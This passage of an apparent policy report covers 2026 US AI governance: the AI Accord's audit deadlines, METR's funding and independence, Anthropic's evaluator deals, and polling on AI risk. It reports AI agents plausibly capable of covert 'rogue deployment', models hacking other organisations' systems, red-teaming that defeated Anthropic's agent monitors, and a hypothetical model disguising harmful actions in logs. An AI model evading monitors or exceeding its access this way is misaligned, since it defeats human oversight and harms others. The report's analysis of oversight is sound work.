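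The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which would help outsiders compare audits. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development, and that the meetings could raise similar concerns. A standard written by government would avoid most of that problem. Congress is considering one in the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent third-party evaluation. Illinois has passed a law requiring safety audits, and California has passed laws creating a process for validating AI auditors.

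### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The other leaders Trump named were Emil Michael from the Pentagon, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and to Susie Wiles, his chief of staff. Sacks was not on CBS News's list of leaders, but he takes part as an outsider.

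The Force coordinates federal policy on AI and is supposed to keep America in the lead. Trump also told it to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and the AI companies. It has 120 days, or until 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the federal government should play in regulation.

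The Force adopted a charter at its first meeting in mid-October and asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to study three groups of risks, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). These were cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The third is close to what AI safety groups have for years asked governments to study.

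It would still be surprising if the Force recommended a strong regulator. Michael had compared warnings of extinction to the philosophy of a death cult, according to World Journal's *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*, a Chinese-language summary of a Washington Post report. Sacks's views are well known. But Wiles had wanted some guardrails in the spring, and Ferguson's FTC is investigating several of the companies that signed the Accord. A subpoena gives him more power over those companies than anything they promised Trump, but the Force also needs their cooperation.

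The Justice Department launched its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss lead it and report to Todd Blanche, the attorney general. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force targets foreign states and the people they sponsor, international criminal groups, and "individual or corporate actors engaged in fraud".

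Prosecutors are well placed to deal with a spy who steals a model or a gang that uses one to steal from pensioners, but they are much less useful when a model does harm that nobody intended, because there may be no criminal to charge. The task force therefore adds little to the checks in the Accord. "Fraud" is a broad term, and the department had charged the Southern Poverty Law Center with it in April, but nothing public suggests that the task force is looking at AI safety nonprofits.

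### The December deadlines

On 3 December members of the Force met representatives of the six companies and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account of what they agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
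- By 31 January 2027, the companies will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Also by 31 January, each company "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

Each company's board will have its own committee, so there will be six committees, and no joint body will judge all the companies. The order of the dates is also a little odd, because an auditor who starts work on 1 January may have no minimum standard to audit against until the end of the month. It is unclear from the White House's wording whether the six companies will share one standard or each write their own.

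The White House also changed the terms slightly. In September the companies agreed to "partner with" an auditor *or evaluator*, and in December, by its account, they agreed to "hire" an auditor. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, so they can partner with it but can't really hire it. The December wording comes from a short statement to the press, and probably nobody chose "hire" with METR in mind. Still, a company that wanted to avoid displeasing the White House might take the word as a reason to prefer a professional firm.

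### What METR does and who pays for it

METR studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. It began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, which the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano led. Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, ran the team and still runs METR, which became independent in 2023, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026).

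METR's early work gave it little power over anyone. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people not to say it had audited GPT-4 or Claude. It called those projects informal pilots or research collaborations, done under confidentiality agreements and without the access needed for a proper evaluation.

By 2026 METR could see much more, and for its first Frontier Risk Report it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The four companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the report, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The published conclusion was still unflattering to them.

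METR also tests the companies' safeguards by trying to defeat them. In March 2026 it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee reported a similar result at OpenAI. METR's *Updates* includes both exercises, along with written testimony that METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate the day after the Accord.

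Donors pay for nearly all of METR's work. In 2024 it received about $17 million of the $38 million given through the Audacious Project, a TED funding initiative, for a joint project with RAND, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026 it announced around $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. Its listed supporters include the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, Britain's AI Security Institute and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. METR also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office.

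METR takes no money from AI companies and now refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Barnes once wrote in *Quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding.

The companies do give METR a lot of free use of their models. They charge customers by the token, a small chunk of text, so this free use has a cash value, though METR can't spend it as money.

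### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

Sacks said on X in September that METR was too close to Anthropic to count as independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a fuller case for the same conclusion, starting with METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Christiano once shared a house with Amodei, according to New York Post reporting cited in Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026).

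Gyges argues that these ties would disqualify an accountant, who can't audit people he has lived with or dated. METR answers that it takes no money from AI companies, tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses the ones that remain. Disclosure lets readers discount a verdict when the evaluator has friends at the company, but it doesn't remove the evaluator's temptation to be kind to them. Gyges is right that accountants work to a stricter rule.

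The argument about donors is weaker. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main funder, invested in Anthropic. Coefficient has funded RAND, and Gyges reports that a RAND programme recently gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits that he can't prove it. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million, it is about a seventh of the total. For the argument to hold, METR would have to soften a report on Anthropic to protect the value of Moskovitz's investment, because some of the profits might later reach METR through two grants.

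The Substack writer Kevin Bass spread a version of this theory in a post that drew nearly 5 million views. In *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Protos repeated it without checking it. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, replied that the shares had not gone to Coefficient, and Moskovitz said they were "entirely in our foundation". The stake may now be worth more than $7 billion, at the top end of the estimates Protos cites, so the donors have a large financial interest in Anthropic. The theory is weak where it links that interest to METR's judgement.

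Free tokens and access matter more because Anthropic can cut them off directly. If it did, METR would lose much of its ability to study Claude, although it could still study other companies' models.

METR's ties to those other companies also complicate Sacks's claim. Its staff include former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and it has similar arrangements with all three, so it looks close to the industry as a whole rather than to Anthropic in particular. Its findings about Anthropic have been mixed. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method behind one of the company's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low.

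METR is linked to effective altruism. Some of its money comes from funders tied to the movement, several prominent staff members used to work at Coefficient, and it shares the movement's worry about losing control of AI. These links don't make it dependent on Anthropic, which is what an auditor would need to avoid.

### Did Anthropic bring in Accenture because of Sacks?

World Journal notes that Anthropic announced a deal with the consulting firm Accenture soon after Sacks's post. The dates support the sequence:

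- In the week before 16 September, Anthropic announced that METR would spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which its models had hacked into other organisations' systems.
- On 12 September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and named METR as an example.
- By 15 September, Sacks had questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic, as El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* also reports.
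- On 18 September, Anthropic announced the Accenture deal.
- On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access.

This doesn't show that Sacks caused the deal. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), and companies rarely settle a commitment of that size in under a week. The two companies were already business partners. Anthropic also said it was in talks with METR about similar work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. If Anthropic had wanted to satisfy Sacks by dropping METR, it probably would not have given METR more access four weeks later. The criticism may have affected when or how Anthropic announced the deal, but there is no evidence of that either.

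Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. It will test the safeguards on Anthropic's models, assess whether the models behave as intended, and "red-team" them (try to make them misbehave). The deal is not exclusive, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, but says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long run.

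After Accenture's appointment, Sacks was still not convinced that nonprofits should stay involved. Around the start of October, he said on his podcast that professional auditors should oversee AI, not non-governmental organisations. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation replied that Trump's allies were trying to smear anyone who pushed for meaningful regulation.

### What an evaluator may see and publish

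Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they can publish without the company's approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

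Other evaluators get less access than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest level, where it does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. In October, METR was the only evaluator at the top level, although Anthropic had promised embedded evaluators employee-like access when it announced the Accenture deal.

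Redactions can still remove a lot. METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's contribution to the research explained most of the speed-up. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliamentary committee responsible for science and business, asked about the missing passages. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to supply them, saying they were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Her reason may well be good, but Byrne cannot check it, and it is broader than the examples of permitted redactions that Anthropic gave in October.

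An evaluator also needs employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. Whoever is right, staff who fear for their jobs will tell an evaluator less, and a contract between the company and the evaluator can't fully make up for that.

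### Nonprofits, consultants and the government compared

The government's own testing centre, CAISI, is the third candidate for this work.

| | METR | Accenture | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Specialists in AI agents, but only about 35 staff | A specialist AI business inside a very large consulting firm | Government experts, some with classified knowledge of weapons |
| Who pays | Donors; AI companies also give free use of models | Anthropic, for now | Taxpayers, $10 million a year |
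| Access to models | Employee-like access for six people at Anthropic; has tested internal models at three other companies | Employee-like access promised at Anthropic | Early access under voluntary agreements, often with safeguards reduced |
| Power to publish | No approval needed at Anthropic, apart from redactions | No agreed standard for reporting when the deal began | Officials decide, and have lately published little about particular models |

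METR, Accenture and CAISI can each check a company's AI systems only if the company agrees. A company could end METR's access or Accenture's contract, or decline to renew its agreement with CAISI. This is a reason to require access by law, though Gyges treats it as a reason to reject METR.

### The case for professional auditors

Professional firms have enough people to check AI companies. Anthropic employs thousands, and Gyges doubts that METR's staff of 35 could even keep a record of what they are all doing. A large consulting or accounting firm can assign hundreds of people to a job and serve several AI companies at once.

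Much of the work the Accord describes is also ordinary auditing. For example, if a company claims to log every action its AI agents take, an auditor can pick a thousand actions at random and check whether each one is in the log. The auditor needs patience and independence, but not a theory about whether AI will cause human extinction.

The best argument for Sacks's position is that METR may have a financial motive to find that AI is dangerous. Its donors give because they think AI might be dangerous, and some would presumably fund something else if METR kept finding that the danger was small. An auditor with a fixed fee gets paid whatever it finds. Accountants also have professional rules about conflicts of interest, and clients and investors can sue them for bad work.

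However, Accenture is a consulting firm, and the rules for auditing company accounts don't cover AI evaluations. Sacks is asking companies to rely on a profession that barely exists, though California's plan for validating AI auditors might eventually produce one comparable to financial auditing.

### The case against them

An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to keep the company happy, and Accenture also has other business that depends on Claude. It agreed last year to train 30,000 people on Claude so they could help clients use it, and it sells a security product that runs on Claude, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*. A damaging report on Claude would hurt products that Accenture sells to its own customers.

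On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence should mean for evaluators. They wrote that evaluators should not be owned or governed by AI companies, have other significant commercial business with them, or accept any reward that depends on their findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition on commercial business. METR does better, although a critic could argue that it would lose its free tokens if its findings became too harsh.

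A conventional audit can also miss dangerous behavior. The log in the example above might contain every action and still not reveal the danger, because the model had learned to make a harmful action look harmless. The control would be "operating as intended", as the Accord requires, but it would be inadequate. METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring by spending three weeks trying to beat it. Faculty will also do red-teaming, so a professional firm can learn to do this, but the skill is rare, and a good record in auditing accounts is not evidence that a firm has it.

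It would probably be sensible to use both, with auditors checking that the controls exist and specialists trying to break them. The Accord allows this, and Anthropic is already doing it. Payment is harder to fix because someone other than the companies would have to provide the money. Anthropic expects to spend an average of at least $200 million a year to build up evaluation, 20 times CAISI's entire budget.

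## Did the campaign change public opinion or the movement?

Polls show no sign that the September 2026 campaign against effective altruism made Americans less worried about AI. Most Americans wanted slower AI development or stricter rules before the campaign began, and most still did in October. The movement's leaders responded to the campaign by explaining themselves more, and they say interest in the movement is growing.

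### Where the 63% comes from

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% believed that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% a moderate one. These groups total 63%, but the largest of them chose the mildest answer. The poll also found that 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue.

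Forlini writes that anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown since the campaign began and cites this poll, but the poll was taken too early to show this. Interviewing ended on 15 September, the day Emil Michael apparently became the first official to connect Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown with effective altruism, according to Singer. A single poll also can't show growth. This one measured opinion just after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, when warnings about AI were widely reported.

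The size of the worried majority also depends on the question. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that only 27% thought AI was *likely* to make humanity extinct when The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Someone who puts the chance at 10% could be concerned about it and call it a moderate risk, but still think it unlikely. So the 63% doesn't mean that most Americans expect AI to kill them.

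### Before and after September

To see whether opinion changed, we need polls that asked the same question more than once. YouGov, Pew Research Center (2026), Quinnipiac and Navigator Research (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) have each run such polls. In the table, YouGov's later figure comes from MarketingProfs and Quinnipiac's earlier one from Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

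| Pollster | Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 46% very or somewhat concerned, 2023 (20,810 adults) | 36%, 27 November to 3 December 2024 (1,110 adults) |
| Pew | How does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel? | 50% more concerned than excited, 9–15 June 2025 | 52%, 22–28 June 2026 (3,488 adults) |
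| Quinnipiac | Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | 55% more harm, March 2026 (1,397 adults) | 53%, published 30 September 2026 |
| Navigator | Do you want more or less regulation of AI? | 60% more, December 2025 | 66%, published 21 October 2026 |

Only the Quinnipiac and Navigator comparisons span the campaign. Quinnipiac's two-point fall is within the March poll's 3.3-point margin of error, so it probably doesn't reflect a real change. Navigator's six-point rise is more notable, but it covers ten months, and many other events in that period could have contributed to it.

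The larger shifts in opinion came earlier. Bloomberg Government describes Quinnipiac's March figure as an 11% increase since April 2025, which presumably means 11 percentage points. YouGov (2025) found that fear of extinction had risen since March of that year, after the low point in 2024. Majority support for slowing AI down goes back to at least July 2023, when YouGov polled 1,001 people for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. In that poll, 72% preferred to slow development and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The sponsor had an interest in that result, but an Ipsos poll published in March 2026, which Singer cites, found similar support, at 66%.

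A gap between left and right also opened before the campaign could have had much effect. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by mid-September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

The first polls after the campaign began found much the same division between the parties. In a YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). A few days later, the polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 points, and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans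 (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 47% chose slowing down, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.

### Why the polls can't isolate the campaign

The attacks on effective altruism were a small part of that autumn's news about AI. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. On 28 September, the last day of AP-NORC's interviews, OpenAI scrapped the release of its latest model because it had appeared too dangerous in testing. People who told Navigator in October that AI needed more regulation could have been thinking of either event, or of electricity bills, and may never have heard of effective altruism.

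Foreign polls help test whether the campaign changed public opinion, because Trump's officials weren't trying to persuade foreigners. Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries, the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), between 55% and 65% in every country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. American politics can't explain why Germans and Spaniards are afraid, so the causes are probably common to all six countries, such as the technology and the news about it.

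Almost one in four Britons polled by Opinium said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Opinium's Priya Minhas attributes this to warnings from people inside the industry, which is plausible, although people are often wrong about why they changed a habit.

None of this proves that the campaign failed. Republican concern might have risen sharply after the summer's incidents if officials hadn't told Republicans that the danger was a hoax. A pollster could test this by showing the Pentagon's slogan to a random half of a sample and then asking everyone the same questions, but the polls above had no such comparison group. The campaign may also have made effective altruism unpopular without changing anyone's mind about AI. The polls wouldn't have shown this because their questions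 were about AI.

### The movement explains itself

Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that "people are curious to learn about us now". "We're on an up right now," he said in the Khaleej Times article, citing attendance at the EA Global conference in New York in mid-October. He gave no figure, and his job gives him a reason to sound encouraging. The movement had grown steadily until FTX collapsed in 2022, so any rise in attendance could partly be recovery from that.

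AFP also spoke to Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at the conference. He had found it "a little bit off-putting" when AI became a major cause for the movement, but now thinks he was "totally wrong" and that without its pioneers nobody would take AI safety very seriously today. People who left the movement because they disliked its turn to AI would not have been at the conference.

Daniela Amodei had already moved away from the label in 2025, so her distance from it can't be a result of this campaign.

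Singer's reply is the fullest public answer to the campaign. He writes that the memo circulating in the White House, titled "opposition research", exaggerates his importance by calling him the movement's philosophical point of reference. He complains that it cites his most controversial views on unrelated subjects without explaining his reasons for them or showing that they influenced effective altruism.

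Singer also says he has never been an AI doomer and has often criticised parts of the movement for giving too much attention to extinction. He cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists in which 61% would have spent the movement's resources on reducing the present suffering of people and animals, and only 35% on long-term causes, which then included AI safety. The survey is good evidence against the memo's picture of a movement that cares more about hypothetical people than living ones. But Singer admits that opinion has since shifted strongly towards AI, so the survey is a worse guide to the movement in 2026.

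Singer no longer sees controlling AI as a long-term question, because he thinks AI could do enormous harm well short of extinction. He mainly fears that Trump will turn AI safety into a partisan issue, as he did with climate change, and make international cooperation impossible. The YouGov figures suggest that the partisan split has begun. However, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, still want the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

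### Critics outside the administration

The Economist calls the movement "admirable, but dangerous" in the leader that Hindustan Times reprinted. It argues that Trump's officials attack the movement's members because that's easier than answering their arguments about AI. It credits effective altruists with predicting the technology's rapid progress, and notes that many recent safety incidents resemble scenarios that appeared on the movement's blogs years ago.

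The magazine is worried about power. It says many effective altruists in Silicon Valley believe that only they can be trusted with AI. They fear a machine that pursues a single wrong goal, but a small group of people who are sure of their own calculations could make the same mistake. This is a better objection than calling the movement a cult, because it doesn't depend on anybody's motives being bad. It applies equally to any other small group that controls the technology, including companies and governments, and it's a reason to want outside checks on all of them.

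The New Republic attacks the movement from the left, accusing it of giving the very rich a moral excuse to accumulate money and power, since a person who plans to do enormous good later can justify almost any fortune now. The magazine accepts that this isn't true of everyone, and that the movement's humbler members often fund worthy projects.

The magazine also objects to ranking good causes against one another. Its example is a charity that spends $10,000 a week on helping former prisoners find work. A bed net costs $2 to $5, and by the magazine's figures every 600 nets save one child, so the same money could save three to eight children a week. A strict effective altruist would conclude that the charity does harm, because it uses money that could have saved lives. Singer once argued that donors shouldn't pay for an American's guide dog when treating blindness in poor countries would do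 far more good.

Donors have limited money, and someone who pays for the guide dog has also chosen who goes without, though many readers will find those conclusions cold. The New Republic is more persuasive when it points out that the answer depends on how one counts. Counting every cancer patient equally directs more research money to diseases of older people, while counting the years a patient may still live favours children, and arithmetic can't determine which method is right.

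The left and the administration disagree about whom the movement serves, and they can hardly both be right. The New Republic sees it as convenient for technology billionaires, while David Sacks sees it as a threat to their industry. Both think a small, wealthy, unelected group has too much influence.

### Republicans against Republicans

On 15 September, while the Pentagon was promoting its slogan, Steve Bannon appeared with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders at the Pro-Human Assembly, a forum in Washington. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that speakers called for a much stronger response to AI. Bannon had already signed the Humans First letter. In Congress, Jay Obernolte has proposed AI bills, but none as strict as the government approval proposed in the letter.

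Trump, Sacks and Michael are on the other side. Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent are somewhere in between, because they pressed for guardrails within an administration that mostly opposes guardrails. Tech Brew (2025) described the division as between the party's populists and its Silicon Valley allies. It was already visible in July 2025, when nearly every Republican senator voted against a ban on state AI laws. However, a senator could vote that way to protect states' rights without wanting any particular rule.

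Republican voters are more divided over how fast AI should develop than over whether to regulate it. Navigator found that 61% of them wanted more regulation, a larger share than among independents. In the Politico poll, Trump's 2024 voters favoured a pause by 44% to 40%. Nearly half also thought the United States shouldn't fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. These views are consistent if those voters want AI to be safer and also want America to have it first.

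AI and data centres have become an issue in close races in Ohio and Michigan. A Washington Post poll of more than 2,500 people in October found that about half of Republicans opposed building new data centres anywhere in the country, and most opposed one near their home. *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report on the poll by iDNES.cz, says that some Republican candidates distanced themselves from the administration's approach because of this opposition. A White House spokeswoman replied that Trump would keep America in the lead while protecting consumers.

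### What the midterms can change

The November elections are a poor measure of what voters think about AI. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation says the public sides with the safety groups, according to World Journal. Polls support him, but few people seem to base their vote on AI.

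Political spending also fell as the vote approached. The two biggest networks of AI super PACs spent $50.7 million on the primaries and then largely stopped, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. The Intercept says the industry pulled back because it saw how people felt about data centres and AI.

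Trump's appointees still run the executive branch, including the testing centre, the Pentagon and the Super Intelligence Force. The elections decide which party controls each chamber of the new Congress, which takes office on 3 January 2027. The majority party in each chamber chooses the committee chairs, who call hearings and can usually subpoena documents. Minority members can request documents but can't normally force anyone to hand them over.

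Howard Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, while the old Congress is still sitting, and senators could ask him why his department's testing centre has published so little. The Super Intelligence Force should report around 1 February, so its advice on regulation will go to the new Congress. Pending bills expire on 3 January, so members would have to reintroduce Obernolte's bill on the testing centre and Ted Lieu's "kill switch" bill if they haven't passed by then.

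We can only speculate about how the new chairs will use their powers. A Democratic chair might demand the centre's unpublished evaluations, or the Pentagon's records on its decision to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A Republican chair could do the same, but would risk embarrassing a president of the same party. Passing strict rules would be much harder than holding hearings, because Trump could veto the rules and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Increasing the centre's budget would be easier than passing rules, because a president is less likely to veto a large spending bill over one small item, and even doubling the budget would cost only another $10 million a year.
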